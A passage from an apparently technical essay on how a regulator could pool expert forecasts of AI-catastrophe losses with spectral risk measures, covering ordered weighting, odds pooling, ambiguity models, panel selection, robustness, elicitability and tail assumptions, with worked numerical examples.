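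The regulator could use medians instead. With an odd number of experts, the median of their probabilities at each loss gives the same distribution as the median of their losses at each probability level. In the three-expert example, this is B's distribution, and the power-weighted figure is $100 billion. The median is robust to a single wild estimate, but here that means expert C could raise its loss estimate to $100,000 billion without changing the result.

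### Ranking the experts

Ronald Yager introduced *ordered weighted averaging* in 1988. The user sorts the scores from highest to lowest and gives each a weight based on its rank, regardless of who gave the score. Equal weights produce the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the highest score produces the maximum.

A regulator can derive the position weights from a weighting function by cutting the probability scale into as many equal parts as there are experts. For φ(u) = 2u and three experts, the parts contain 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 of the weight. Applied to the experts' expected losses, they give

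(1/9 × 0.1) + (3/9 × 10) + (5/9 × 500) ≈ $281 billion

This regulator is averse to relying on an expert who turns out to be too optimistic, but is risk-neutral about the losses themselves. If C instead forecast a certain loss of $500 billion every year, C's expected loss would be the same, so the figure would stay at $281 billion. Pooling first with power weights would give $319 billion instead of $1,303 billion, because C would no longer be forecasting a rare disaster.

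If a regulator uses the same weighting function for both methods, ranking the experts' expected losses never gives a higher figure than pooling first, because averaging each expert's outcomes reduces the spread of the losses being weighted. For φ(u) = 2u, pooling first gives $337 billion.

The regulator could also rank figures that already include risk aversion, such as the experts' 99% expected shortfalls. Applying the same position weights to these gives about $5,890 billion, 60% more than weighting first. This method applies risk aversion twice, once to outcomes and once to experts. A regulator might want both, but it should choose and justify them separately. Pooling first uses a single weighting function but gives an even higher figure, $10,000 billion, because the function acts on the experts' disagreement as well as on the outcomes.

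A drawback of ranking is that C gets five-ninths of the weight for having the highest figure, regardless of the quality of C's reasons. Different experts can also rank highest for different dangers. Suppose that A expects annual losses of $500 billion from accidents and $0.1 billion from misuse, C expects the reverse, and B expects $10 billion from each. Ranking the experts separately for each danger gives $281 billion twice, or $562 billion in total. Ranking them by their totals gives $447 billion. A regulator that uses this method should therefore rank the experts only once, by the total loss each expects.

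### The geometric mean of odds

Forecasters often pool probabilities by multiplying instead of adding, for example by taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A puts the odds of any catastrophe at 1 to 999, B at 1 to 99, and C at 1 to 19. The geometric mean of these odds, the cube root of their product, is about 1 to 123. That makes the chance of a catastrophe about 0.80%, compared with 2.03% in the linear pool.

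*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay that opposes this method, considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The average probability is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. Which is better depends on why the experts disagree. If one of A, B and C has the right probability and each is equally likely to be right, catastrophes will happen in 2.03% of such cases in the long run, so a regulator that used 0.80% would set aside too little.

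But the experts may each hold part of the evidence, and then averaging can underuse what the most confident expert knows. Suppose A finds strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely and lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%. The linear pool hardly moves, from 2.03% to 2.00%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 0.80% to 0.17%. The geometric mean also has the advantage that, if the experts agree on how far new evidence should shift the odds, the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling.

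The geometric mean has often been more accurate than the average on large sets of ordinary forecasting questions, but those results are little evidence about which is better for events this rare. In 500 events like the one in the example, we would expect about four catastrophes if the chance were 0.80% and about ten if it were 2.03%, but nobody has a record of 500 such events.

A spectral measure raises a more basic difficulty, because the regulator needs probabilities for every size of loss. A and B see no chance of losing more than $1,000 billion, so the geometric mean for such losses is zero whatever C believes. If A and B each put the chance at one in a million, the geometric mean would be about 0.004%, and at one in a billion it would be a hundred times smaller. The linear pool gives 1.67% in all these cases. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on the difference between a one-in-a-million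 and a one-in-a-billion chance of an AI catastrophe, which no expert can reliably tell apart.

A regulator could use the geometric mean only for the chance of any catastrophe and combine the severities in some other way. If it also took the geometric mean of the severities, the combined forecast would be a 0.80% chance of losing $1,000 billion, an expected loss of $8 billion. That is about a twentieth of the linear pool's expected loss.

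### Tests on forecasts with known outcomes

Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the linear pool with quantile averaging on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give probabilities for American growth and inflation. Quantile averaging was more accurate both when the linear pool was too narrow and when it was too wide.

Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison with data up to the end of 2023, which gave them 168 quarters for growth and 221 for inflation. They added a similar European survey, weekly forecasts of Covid deaths by American research teams, and daily forecasts of Nordic electricity prices by statistical models. A distribution scores better when it is narrow and close to the outcome. The table shows how much more accurate each method was than the linear pool, with all forecasters weighted equally.

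| Forecasts | Quantile averaging | Angular averaging |
|---|---|---|
| US growth | −0.2% | +0.6% |
| US inflation | +1.4% | +1.6% |
| Euro area growth | −1.3% | 0.0% |
| Euro area inflation | −1.6% | 0.0% |
| Euro area unemployment | −2.9% | −0.9% |
| Covid deaths, whole US | +5.5% | +4.8% |
| Covid deaths, average over US and states | −5.0% | +0.8% |
| Electricity prices, three models | −1.4% | +0.6% |

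Quantile averaging did worse than the linear pool in six of the eight rows, so the 2013 result doesn't hold in general. Angular averaging did better, but its angle was fitted to past outcomes. The best angle for Covid deaths also stayed close to horizontal in Florida and close to vertical in Texas, although the disease and many of the forecasting teams were the same. A regulator therefore has little reason to expect that an angle fitted to another subject would suit AI catastrophes.

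Accuracy averaged over the whole distribution can also hide accuracy in the tail, which matters most for a spectral measure. In forecasts of Covid deaths, quantile averaging was less accurate than the linear pool overall but more accurate at the extreme upper quantiles. However, the teams submitted no quantiles above 99%.

Cooke's evidence is closer to the regulator's problem because it comes from specialists who had to rely on judgment. Cooke used 49 studies in which 530 experts estimated unknown quantities and also answered 580 test questions from their fields. The researchers knew the answers to the test questions, so they could check whether the true values fell within the stated ranges as often as they should. At the usual 5% significance level, the quantile average failed this check in 28 of the 49 studies, while the equally weighted linear pool failed in two.

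The likely reason is that most of the experts were overconfident. Only 140 of the 530 passed the check on their own. The linear pool's extra width makes up for ranges that are too narrow, but quantile averaging leaves them narrow. If the experts had been well calibrated, the pool would have been too wide. Yu, Taylor and Meng also mention this risk in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*. Even in Cooke's data, the extra width made the linear pools about half as informative as the quantile averages on Cooke's measure.

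Cooke also tested a linear pool that gave more weight to the experts who did best on the test questions. It had the best combination of accuracy and informativeness in 40 of the 49 studies, although Cooke scored it on the same questions that had set the weights. A regulator could copy the idea by asking A, B and C about AI incidents whose costs are already known, but success on those questions might not carry over to losses thousands of times larger. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, also describe a "forecast combination puzzle" in which simple averages often beat more complicated weights that should in theory be better.

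### Ninety forecasts of stock-market losses

Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, come closest to testing the order of operations for a spectral measure. They used 90 statistical methods to forecast the next day's losses on six stock indices, including the S&P 500 and the FTSE 100. Each method gave a value-at-risk and an expected shortfall for the worst 2.5% of days.

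Averaging the 90 methods' shortfalls is weighting first. To pool first, Taylor and Wang averaged the methods' whole distributions and took the shortfall of the result. Only 23 methods supplied a whole distribution, so for each of the other 67 they chose a flexible bell-shaped curve that matched the method's two numbers as closely as possible.

Over 1,800 test days, pooling first was 14.4% more accurate than a simple benchmark based on the previous 250 days, compared with 14.1% for weighting first and 14.3% for an average that left out the mildest forecasts (a form of ordered weighting). Pooling first passed all four statistical checks on all six indices, while weighting first failed one check on two indices and a different check on one. The three accuracy gains are close, but all the results suggest that the 90 methods tended to underestimate risk, so a more pessimistic combination improved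 the forecasts.

This advantage depended on the fitting period and the methods included. When Taylor and Wang fitted everything to the previous 900 days instead of 1,800, pooling first led by one percentage point with all 90 methods (16.0% against 15.0%). With a selection of 14 methods, it was slightly behind (15.4% against 15.7%). The best results came from small, varied groups of methods with weights based on past accuracy, which reached 17.4%.

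*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) lets each model's weight vary by quantile, so a model can count for more in the tail than in the middle of the distribution. The most flexible version of the method did very well across 34 data sets. A regulator might like to trust A about ordinary years and C about disasters, but Fakoor and colleagues learned their weights from data. They also needed safeguards to stop a higher quantile from coming out below a lower one. Without them, if C had 80% of the weight at the 96% quantile and 10% at the 99.5% quantile, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the combined loss would fall from $8,000 billion at the lower quantile to $1,450 billion at the higher one.

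### Why market data are a poor guide to catastrophes

In 1,800 trading days, a loss in the worst 2.5% should happen about 45 times on each index, so researchers can see which combinations were too optimistic and adjust them. A catastrophe with B's 1% yearly chance would take about 4,500 years to happen 45 times. Without such a record, a regulator can't learn how many mild forecasts to leave out or which experts deserve more weight.

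Even a long market record provides little evidence about much rarer losses. Suppose a forecasting method ignored a crash that has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening on any day. There is an 84% chance that the crash would not occur during the 1,800 test days, in which case ignoring it would not lower the method's score. Cooke's studies have the same limitation. Each had between 7 and 21 test questions, which is enough to reveal ranges that are much too narrow but too few to show whether an expert's 99.9% quantile is accurate.

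The market forecasts also differed far less than opinions about AI do. All 90 methods used the recent price history of the same index, whereas C's expected loss is 5,000 times A's. When forecasts are close together, g is almost a straight line over the range they cover, so the order of operations can have only a small effect. The two orders' scores of 14.4% and 14.1% on stock indices are therefore little help in choosing between $10,000 billion and $3,670 billion.

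The linear pool did well where individual forecasts were too narrow, as most of those from Cooke's experts were. If AI experts are similarly overconfident about the size of a catastrophe, pooling first is the safer choice, though the data don't show how large the correction should be. These results are weaker support for pooling estimates of frequency, because an overconfident expert may overestimate the chance of a catastrophe as easily as underestimate it.

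## Whether expert disagreement may be treated as risk

When a regulator pools the three experts' probabilities and then applies power weighting with a = 0.5, the result is $1,303 billion. About $524 billion of that is there only because A, B and C disagree. If the disagreement is ordinary *risk*, like uncertainty about the throw of a die, this amount belongs in the figure with everything else. If it is *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right, the regulator may want to treat it separately. (Power weighting has a = 0.5 throughout this section.)

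### Trust as a probability

Suppose the regulator believes that exactly one of the three experts has the right probabilities, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The linear pool, with its 1.67% chance of a $10,000 billion loss, is then the regulator's own loss distribution. *Model Uncertainty* (2020) points out that such an averaged probability does not show whether it combines several opinions or comes from one expert. The regulator would get the same $1,303 billion from a single adviser who believed the pooled distribution.

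This equivalence holds for one year but not for several. If all three experts agreed on a 1.67% yearly chance of a $10,000 billion loss, the chance of two or more such losses in 20 years would be about 4%. If only C thinks the loss possible, it is about 9%, because if C is right, the higher risk applies every year. A regulator who simulates several years should therefore draw one expert at random and use that expert's estimates for the whole period.

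A regulator who treats trust as a probability must also update it as evidence arrives. Bayes's rule lowers the trust in C from 33.3% to 32.3% after one year without a catastrophe, and to about 17% after 20 such years.

The weak point in treating expert disagreement as risk is the source of the weights. A regulator with three experts often weights them equally because it has no reason to prefer any of them, not because it has evidence that each is right a third of the time, and all three could be wrong.

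Sometimes the regulator can find out what the experts disagree about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, for example, forecasts of catastrophe depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. If two experts differ only because they expect different rates of progress, the regulator can ask both for estimates under each rate and then put a probability on rapid progress. That part of the disagreement becomes ordinary risk about the pace of progress, which will eventually be observed. Other disagreements are harder to resolve this way, such as the one among the survey's forecasters over whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

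*Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) gives central banks similar advice. It treats disagreement within a committee as information about which models and assumptions the members find relevant, and a plain average would discard that information.

### A separate attitude to ambiguity

The classic case for treating ambiguity separately from risk is an example that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability for blue fits both choices, because the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. In both cases, people choose the bet with known odds.

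A regulator may have good reason to do the same. If it can't say whether C deserves 5% of its trust or 50%, it knows less than someone who is sure the right share is a third, and it may want its figure to reflect this. The drawback is that it may spend more on an unfamiliar danger than on a familiar one that it expects to do more harm.

Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, distinguish two ways of including such an attitude. The first, used in most existing models of ambiguity, is to evaluate the loss under each set of probabilities and then combine the results, as in weighting first. The second is to form a single distribution and then evaluate it, as in pooling first. The single distribution can itself include caution. In their version of the urn, a person might act as if blue had a 25% chance and yellow 28%, although the two together must have a 67% chance. A cautious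 regulator could likewise raise the pooled probability of a $10,000 billion loss above 1.67% before applying its weights.

Caution can also depend on who disagrees. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) gives the example of a person who consults two doctors and two friends about the chance of a good outcome. If the doctors both say 50% while the friends say 20% and 80%, the person leans towards the optimistic friend and acts as if the chance were 53%. If the friends both say 50% while the doctors say 20% and 80%, the person acts as if it were 38%. A regulator could likewise respond more cautiously to disagreement among specialists than to disagreement among commentators.

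### One figure under each expert

Wang and Ziegel (2018), in *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation*, study risk measures that depend on several sets of probabilities. They call each set a "scenario", which here means an expert's loss distribution, not a story about a catastrophe. They define four versions of expected shortfall.

Suppose expert D estimates a 5% chance of losing $500 billion and expert E estimates a 0.5% chance of losing $5,000 billion. Both estimates have an expected shortfall of $500 billion at the 95% level.

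| Version | Calculation | D and E ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Average-ES | Average the experts' expected shortfalls | 500 |
| Max-ES | Take the highest expected shortfall | 500 |
| Integral Max-ES | Take the highest loss at each probability level, then average over the worst 5% | 950 |
| Replicated Max-ES | Draw a loss independently from each expert's distribution, keep the higher one, and take the expected shortfall of the result | 950 |

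Wang and Ziegel prove that each version is at least as high as the one above it. For A, B and C at the 95% level, the average is $3,401 billion. The other three versions are all $10,000 billion because C's losses are the highest at every probability level.

Max-ES is coherent, but it can give inconsistent answers when several parties share a loss. Suppose insurers pay the first $500 billion and the government pays the rest. Expert D gives the highest value for the insurers' share, $500 billion, and expert E gives the highest for the government's, $450 billion. The insurers and the government would together hold $950 billion against a loss that Max-ES values at $500 billion. Integral Max-ES gives $950 billion whether or not the loss is split, but it isn't coherent in general. Replicated Max-ES is coherent and adds up correctly, but it rises as the panel grows even if the experts nearly agree.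 Adding a second expert who almost shared B's view would raise B's expected shortfall at 95% from $200 billion to $398 billion.

Banks and exchanges already use worst cases. Under the Basel rules, a bank calculates its expected shortfall using the most severe 12 months of past market stress. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange sets its margin requirements from the largest loss across a list of hypothetical scenarios. In both examples, someone has vetted the set of cases. If a regulator takes the worst case from a panel of experts, the most pessimistic member decides the loss estimate.

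Using the highest of the experts' expected shortfalls (Max-ES) is not always more cautious than pooling their distributions. If one expert expects a certain loss of $100 billion and another a 2.5% chance of $200 billion, both have an expected shortfall of $100 billion at 95%. Pooling them with equal weights gives $125 billion, because the worst 5% of cases includes losses from both. Wang and Ziegel give a similar counterexample, though they found that Max-ES was almost always higher in real data.

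Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, offer a compromise between the average and the maximum. They start from three requirements for combining the figures from different models:

- If every figure doubles, or rises by the same amount, the result does too.
- If no figure falls, the result doesn't fall.
- If two sets of figures give the same result, a mixture of them never gives a higher one.

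They prove that any rule that meets these requirements is equivalent to choosing a set of possible trust weights and using the weights in it that give the highest average. If the set has one member, the result is an ordinary weighted average, and if it includes all possible weights, the result is the highest expert's figure. For example, a regulator might say that C deserves between 10% and 50% of its trust, with A and B sharing the rest equally. Under power weighting, the three experts' figures are $3 billion, $100 billion and $2,236 billion, so the highest average comes from giving C 50%, and the result is $1,144 billion. The regulator has to defend only a range for C's weight, but the upper end of that range determines the result.

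### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a more gradual approach in 2005. As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains it, a decision-maker calculates the expected utility under each set of probabilities, transforms the results with a function φ, and averages them using a second layer of probabilities, which says how likely each set is to be right. *A new axiomatization for likelihood gambles* (2012) writes the model as

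E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

where f is the option, u reflects the attitude to risk, π is one expert's probabilities, μ is the trust in each expert, and φ reflects the attitude to ambiguity.

A regulator could adapt the original model by replacing its inner expected utility with each expert's spectral figure. If the regulator then squares the three figures, averages the squares and takes the square root, the result under power weighting is $1,292 billion, compared with $780 billion for the plain average and $2,236 billion for the worst case. Using a higher power than the square moves the result towards the worst case.

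Squaring breaks translation invariance, because if every expert's figure rises by $10 billion, the combined figure rises by less than that. An exponential φ restores translation invariance but breaks positive homogeneity. No curved φ preserves both properties, so the resulting risk measure isn't coherent. Kou and Peng's rule does preserve both.

The model also needs trust weights, so it doesn't help a regulator who has no basis for choosing them. The 2012 paper regards φ as a second attitude to risk, because the model applies expected utility theory twice. It can also be impossible to tell a regulator's caution from its beliefs, because a regulator who is neutral about ambiguity but gives C 57% of its trust would reach the same $1,292 billion. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) leaves open when one can distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in attitude if different models allow the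 same events.

If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. Only the average of the experts' probabilities then matters, so their disagreement is ordinary risk. This no longer holds when the inner calculation is a spectral measure. A straight-line φ then gives $780 billion, the result of weighting first, whereas treating disagreement as ordinary risk means pooling first, which gives $1,303 billion. The pooled figure already includes an increase for disagreement, so a regulator who adds a margin for ambiguity to it counts the disagreement twice.

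### Weights from track records

The trust weights that all these methods lack could be based on each expert's performance. Cooke's performance-weighted pool, known as the classical model, scores each expert's answers to test questions in two ways. *Calibration* measures how well the stated ranges match the true answers, and *information* is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff, so narrow ranges don't help an expert who is poorly calibrated.

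The model worked well in Cooke's 49 studies, but no one can check an expert's forecasts of $1,000 billion catastrophes because none has happened. A year without such a catastrophe is weak evidence, since it lowers the trust in C by only one percentage point.

The regulator could score forecasts of smaller or nearer events. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2026. The median expert put them at $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. But nobody can score these forecasts properly until 2030, because nobody will know before then which condition came true.

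Whether a forecast succeeds can also depend on small details of wording. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, so a forecaster who expected early government action was close to right but would get no credit yet.

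AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters had given this a chance of about 2% and experts about 9%. Based on that question alone, a regulator should shift its odds towards the experts by a factor of about four. But predicting how fast AI improves is a different skill from predicting how much damage it will do, so someone who was right about the Olympiad could still be badly wrong about the chance of a catastrophe.

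### Who is on the panel

An expert panel is not a random sample, because an organizer decides whom to invite and those invited decide whether to take part. The share of panelists who agree with C may therefore differ from the share of all AI experts who do. Even if the two shares were equal, they would not be the probability that C is right.

The next table shows what happens when the regulator adds three members who repeat an existing view, or leaves C out. All members are trusted equally.

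| Panel ($ billion) | Expected loss | Power weighting, pooled | Expected shortfall at 99%, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 170 | 1,303 | 10,000 |
| Three more who agree with A | 85 | 922 | 8,500 |
| Three more who agree with C | 335 | 1,830 | 10,000 |
| A and B only | 5 | 71 | 505 |

The expected loss is about four times as high with the pessimistic additions as with the optimistic ones, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Under power weighting, the ratio is about two. Expected shortfall changes still less, because the catastrophe in C's estimate accounts for most of the worst 1% of cases even when C is one of six experts. Strong risk aversion makes the number of pessimists matter less and the presence of at least one matter more.

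Experts learn from one another, read the same papers and sometimes work for the same few companies, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred experts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. A Delphi survey may make this worse, because participants see one another's answers before revising their own.

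One remedy is to group experts who rely on the same evidence or argument, and give each group a fixed share of the trust. Adding an expert to a group would then have little effect. But someone has to choose the groups, and a different grouping would again change the figure.

### One extreme estimate

Without C, the power-weighted figure falls from $1,303 billion to $71 billion, so about 95% of it depends on one person. Giving C only 5% of the trust and splitting the rest equally between A and B still leaves the figure at $535 billion.

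Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, show that this difficulty affects all spectral measures. They study risk estimates that a bank calculates from recorded or simulated losses, and call an estimate *robust* if a small change in the true loss distribution can cause only a small change in the distribution of the estimates, however large the sample. An estimate that applies smooth weights to the quantiles of the data is robust only if the weights are zero near both ends of the probability scale. Spectral weights never fall as losses grow, so they can't be zero at the worst end, and Cont and colleagues conclude that coherence and robustness conflict.

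In their example of 1,000 simulated losses on a bank's portfolio, value-at-risk at 99% was $8.9 million and expected shortfall was $9.3 million. Adding one loss of $20 million would raise the expected shortfall by about 12%. This increase grows in proportion to the added loss, whereas the effect on value-at-risk is limited.

The estimation method also matters. If the bank first fits a bell curve to its data, the influence of an added loss grows with the square of its size, even for value-at-risk. A regulator who fits smooth curves to experts' answers could have a similar problem.

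Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012) reply that this standard of robustness doesn't suit risk measurement. They propose an index that compares risk measures by their degree of robustness, which trades off against sensitivity to the tail. Cont and colleagues also admit that the strictest version of their standard would rule out even an ordinary average. The reply is persuasive for catastrophes, because a risk measure that doesn't respond to the worst outcomes is of little use. Still, the result means that a regulator who wants coherence has to examine extreme estimates individually, since the formula won't limit their influence.

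Cont and colleagues suggest a robust alternative that averages the quantiles over a range and leaves out the most extreme ones. In the case where B is unsure of the damage, B sees a 0.9% chance of losing $100 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $9,100 billion. Expected shortfall at 99% is $1,000 billion. If the average stops at the 99.9% quantile, it is only $100 billion, because it excludes the larger catastrophe. The same rule would value A's catastrophe at zero.

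Trimming the panel instead of the distribution has a similar effect. With three experts, dropping the highest and lowest estimates leaves only B's, as taking the median does. This makes sense if an extreme answer is probably a slip, such as a misplaced zero, but less sense if C has found a danger that the others overlooked. Catching such dangers is one of the main reasons for consulting several experts. The regulator should first ask C to explain the estimate, and ask A and B to respond. If it still can't decide, it can publish the figure with and without C's estimate.

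### Hyperanxious estimates

Carpenter and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which a frightening story leads to a "hyperanxious" estimate of probability or severity. They define a *red line event* as one whose expected loss would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay the adoption of AI. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, a single story can mistakenly push the total over that threshold. An analyst who had never thought of the story might then do better. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance the anxious one.

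Their solution is to rely on the separate underwriters to lower the probability. But they don't model how this happens, and say only that it would probably depend on the underwriters' experience, expertise and capacity.

Underwriters may also lack a commercial reason to lower their estimates. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019) observes that an insurer runs no business risk by overestimating a danger until a competitor estimates it more accurately and charges less. Such a competitor is unlikely for a $10 trillion loss, because private insurers cannot cover nearly that much. An underwriter might have less reason to exaggerate if the regulator paid it only for an estimate.

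Even if the underwriters correct the probability, spectral weights partly offset the correction. Suppose a story about a $10 trillion catastrophe first gets a 5% yearly chance, and the underwriters reduce it a hundredfold, to 0.05%.

| Weighting ($ billion) | At 5% | At 0.05% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (expected loss) | 500 | 5 | 100 times |
| Exponential, k = 10 | 3,935 | 50 | 79 times |
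| Wang transform, θ = 0.5 | 1,261 | 26 | 48 times |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 10,000 | 500 | 20 times |
| Power, a = 0.5 | 2,236 | 224 | 10 times |

Power weighting takes the square root of the probability, so correcting the probability down by a factor of 100 reduces the figure only by a factor of 10. To reduce the figure by a factor of 100, the underwriters would have to cut the probability by a factor of 10,000, from 5% to 0.0005%. Carpenter and colleagues' framework is risk-neutral, so its figure falls in proportion to the probability. A regulator who adds power weights to the framework would also weaken its main protection against hyperanxious stories.

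The table assumes that the catastrophe is the only danger. If the regulator already counts a separate 5% chance of an equally large loss, and the two can't happen in the same year, the same correction divides the story's contribution by about 83, because the square root curve is flatter above 5%. The protection is therefore weakest for a story whose losses are far larger than any others on the list, and anxiety is also most likely to have inflated the estimate for such a story.

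### Exaggeration and honest scoring

The calculations so far assume that the experts are honest. But an expert who knows the weights and wants stricter regulation can work out which answer would have the most effect. Under power weighting, exaggerating the damage is more effective than exaggerating the probability. If C raises its loss estimate tenfold, to $100,000 billion, the pooled figure rises from $1,303 billion to about $12,900 billion. If C instead raises its probability fourfold, to 20%, the figure only doubles.

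Experts who want looser regulation can barely lower the pooled figure by changing their own estimates. If A lowers its probability to zero, the figure falls by about $0.1 billion. These experts would achieve more by getting like-minded people onto the panel.

Paying experts by a *scoring rule* can encourage honesty. The rule is a formula that compares each forecast with what happens, and experts get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A figure is *elicitable* if such a rule exists for it. The expected loss is elicitable because an expert minimizes the expected squared error by reporting it, and quantiles are elicitable too.

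Ziegel proved that no other spectral measure is elicitable if experts may give distributions with only two possible outcomes, as A, B and C all do. If a scoring rule exists and two distributions have the same figure, any mixture of them must also have that figure, because the report that scores best for both also scores best for the mixture. The proof shows that the other spectral measures violate this condition. Under power weighting, for example, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 billion and a certain loss of $100 billion both have a figure of $100 billion, but an even chance of facing either has a figure of about $135 billion. If the regulator asked B for the spectral figure and scored the answer by squared error, B would do best to report the expected loss of $10 billion instead of $100 billion.

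*Expectiles* are an alternative for a regulator that wants one coherent figure it can score. An expectile minimizes a squared error that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. If the penalty for underestimates is nine times as heavy, B's expectile is about $83 billion. According to Ziegel, expectiles are the only elicitable coherent measures that depend on the loss distribution alone. They aren't spectral, because when two losses rise and fall together, the expectile of their total doesn't generally equal the sum of their separate expectiles, as *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes.

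Some spectral measures become scorable if the expert also reports other quantities. Fissler and Ziegel show in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) that this works for a mixture of finitely many expected shortfalls. For expected shortfall at a single level, the expert also reports the quantile at that level. The result doesn't cover exponential weights, power weights or the Wang transform, which mix expected shortfalls over a continuous range of levels. It also requires the quantiles to be unique, and B's 99% quantile isn't, because any loss from zero to $1,000 billion has a 99% chance of not being exceeded.

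Kou and Peng object that joint scoring can rank forecasters wrongly. In one example, a bank reports the right value-at-risk but understates its expected shortfall by up to 45%. It still scores better than a rival that reports the right expected shortfall and understates value-at-risk by the same percentage. This is a serious problem for choosing between two flawed forecasts, but it matters less for encouraging honesty, because an expert who reports both numbers truthfully still has the best expected score.

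The regulator can avoid most of these difficulties by asking each expert for a loss distribution and calculating the spectral figure itself. Scoring rules can reward experts for reporting a whole distribution honestly, whatever weights the regulator applies later. For rare events, however, the reward for honesty is small. Suppose B believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and the regulator fines B $1 million times the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the catastrophe happens, 0 if it doesn't). Saying 5% instead of 1% would cost B about $1,600 a year on average, while raising the pooled power-weighted figure by about $41 billion. An expert with strong views about regulation might pay that, so the regulator would do better to rely on experts having to defend their estimates in public.

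## Where the tail weights become arbitrary

Even experts who answer honestly and defend their estimates in public know little about the largest losses, which get the most weight. Where they can't give an estimate, the regulator has to rely on a fitted curve, a maximum loss, a price for human lives, or the assumption that its list of scenarios is complete. Any of these choices can change the resulting figure severalfold.

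### Weight beyond the last answer

Suppose the regulator asks each expert for quantiles only up to 95%. The middle column of this table gives the share of the total weight that falls on losses no expert has estimated. The last column gives what that share would be if the experts could estimate every quantile up to 99.9%.

| Weighting | Weight above the 95% level | Weight above the 99.9% level |
|---|---|---|
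| Equal weights (expected loss) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Wang transform, θ = 0.5 | 13% | 0.5% |
| Power, a = 0.5 | 22% | 3% |
| Exponential, k = 10 | 39% | 1% |
| Exponential, k = 100 | 99% | 10% |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 100% | 10% |

Expected shortfall at 99% then depends entirely on the curve fitted to the experts' answers. For the other weightings, these shares understate the dependence on the fitted curve, because the losses above the 95% level are also the largest.

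For example, expert F estimates a 50% chance that the ordinary damage AI systems do in a year exceeds $10 billion, and a 5% chance that it exceeds $50 billion. An analyst could extend this pattern by assuming that every further $40 billion makes a loss ten times less likely, which gives a thin tail. The analyst could also assume that every further fivefold increase makes a loss ten times less likely. This gives a *Pareto* tail, in which the probability falls as a power of the loss. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, lies between the two.

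All three curves pass exactly through F's two answers.

| Curve ($ billion) | 99% quantile | Expected loss | Exponential weights, k = 10 | Expected shortfall, 99% | Power weights, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | 78 | 15 | 48 | 95 | 33 |
| Lognormal | 97 | 16 | 53 | 143 | 44 |
| Pareto | 154 | 20 | 92 | 512 | Infinite |

The highest expected loss is about a third above the lowest, but the highest expected shortfall is more than five times the lowest. Power weights give either a moderate figure or no finite figure. Nothing in F favours one curve over another.

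The regulator could also ask F for the 99% quantile. F would have to judge whether the loss with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being exceeded is nearer $78 billion or $154 billion, and the curves would still diverge further out. For a rare catastrophe such as expert B's, quantiles up to 95% are no help because they are all zero. Asking separately about severity avoids those zeros, but B's answers about severity will also stop at some quantile.

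### Weights that stop rising

Expected shortfall and exponential weighting both cap the weight on any outcome. The cap limits the risk figure, but it also limits how much aversion to very rare disasters the regulator can express. The four dangers in the next table each have an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Each figure is calculated as if that danger were the only one.

| Danger ($ billion) | Expected shortfall, 99% | Exponential, k = 10 | Wang transform, θ = 0.5 | Power, a = 0.5 |
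|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing 100 | 100 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 4.8 | 32 |
| 0.01% chance of losing 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 6.4 | 100 |
| 0.001% chance of losing 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 8.3 | 316 |

For any event with a chance of 1% or less, expected shortfall at 99% is exactly 100 times the expected loss. A regulator who uses it to compare such events one at a time will rank them as a risk-neutral regulator would. Exponential weights have almost the same effect, with a multiplier of 10 instead of 100.

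Pichler (2018), in *The Natural Banach Space for Version Independent Risk Measures*, proves the general rule that for losses that can't be negative, a spectral figure is never below the expected loss and never above the expected loss times the maximum weight. The rule also covers Dowd and colleagues' second power family, φ(u) = nuⁿ⁻¹ with n above 1. Its maximum weight is n, so with n = 5 a catastrophe never counts for more than five times its expected loss, however rare or severe it is.

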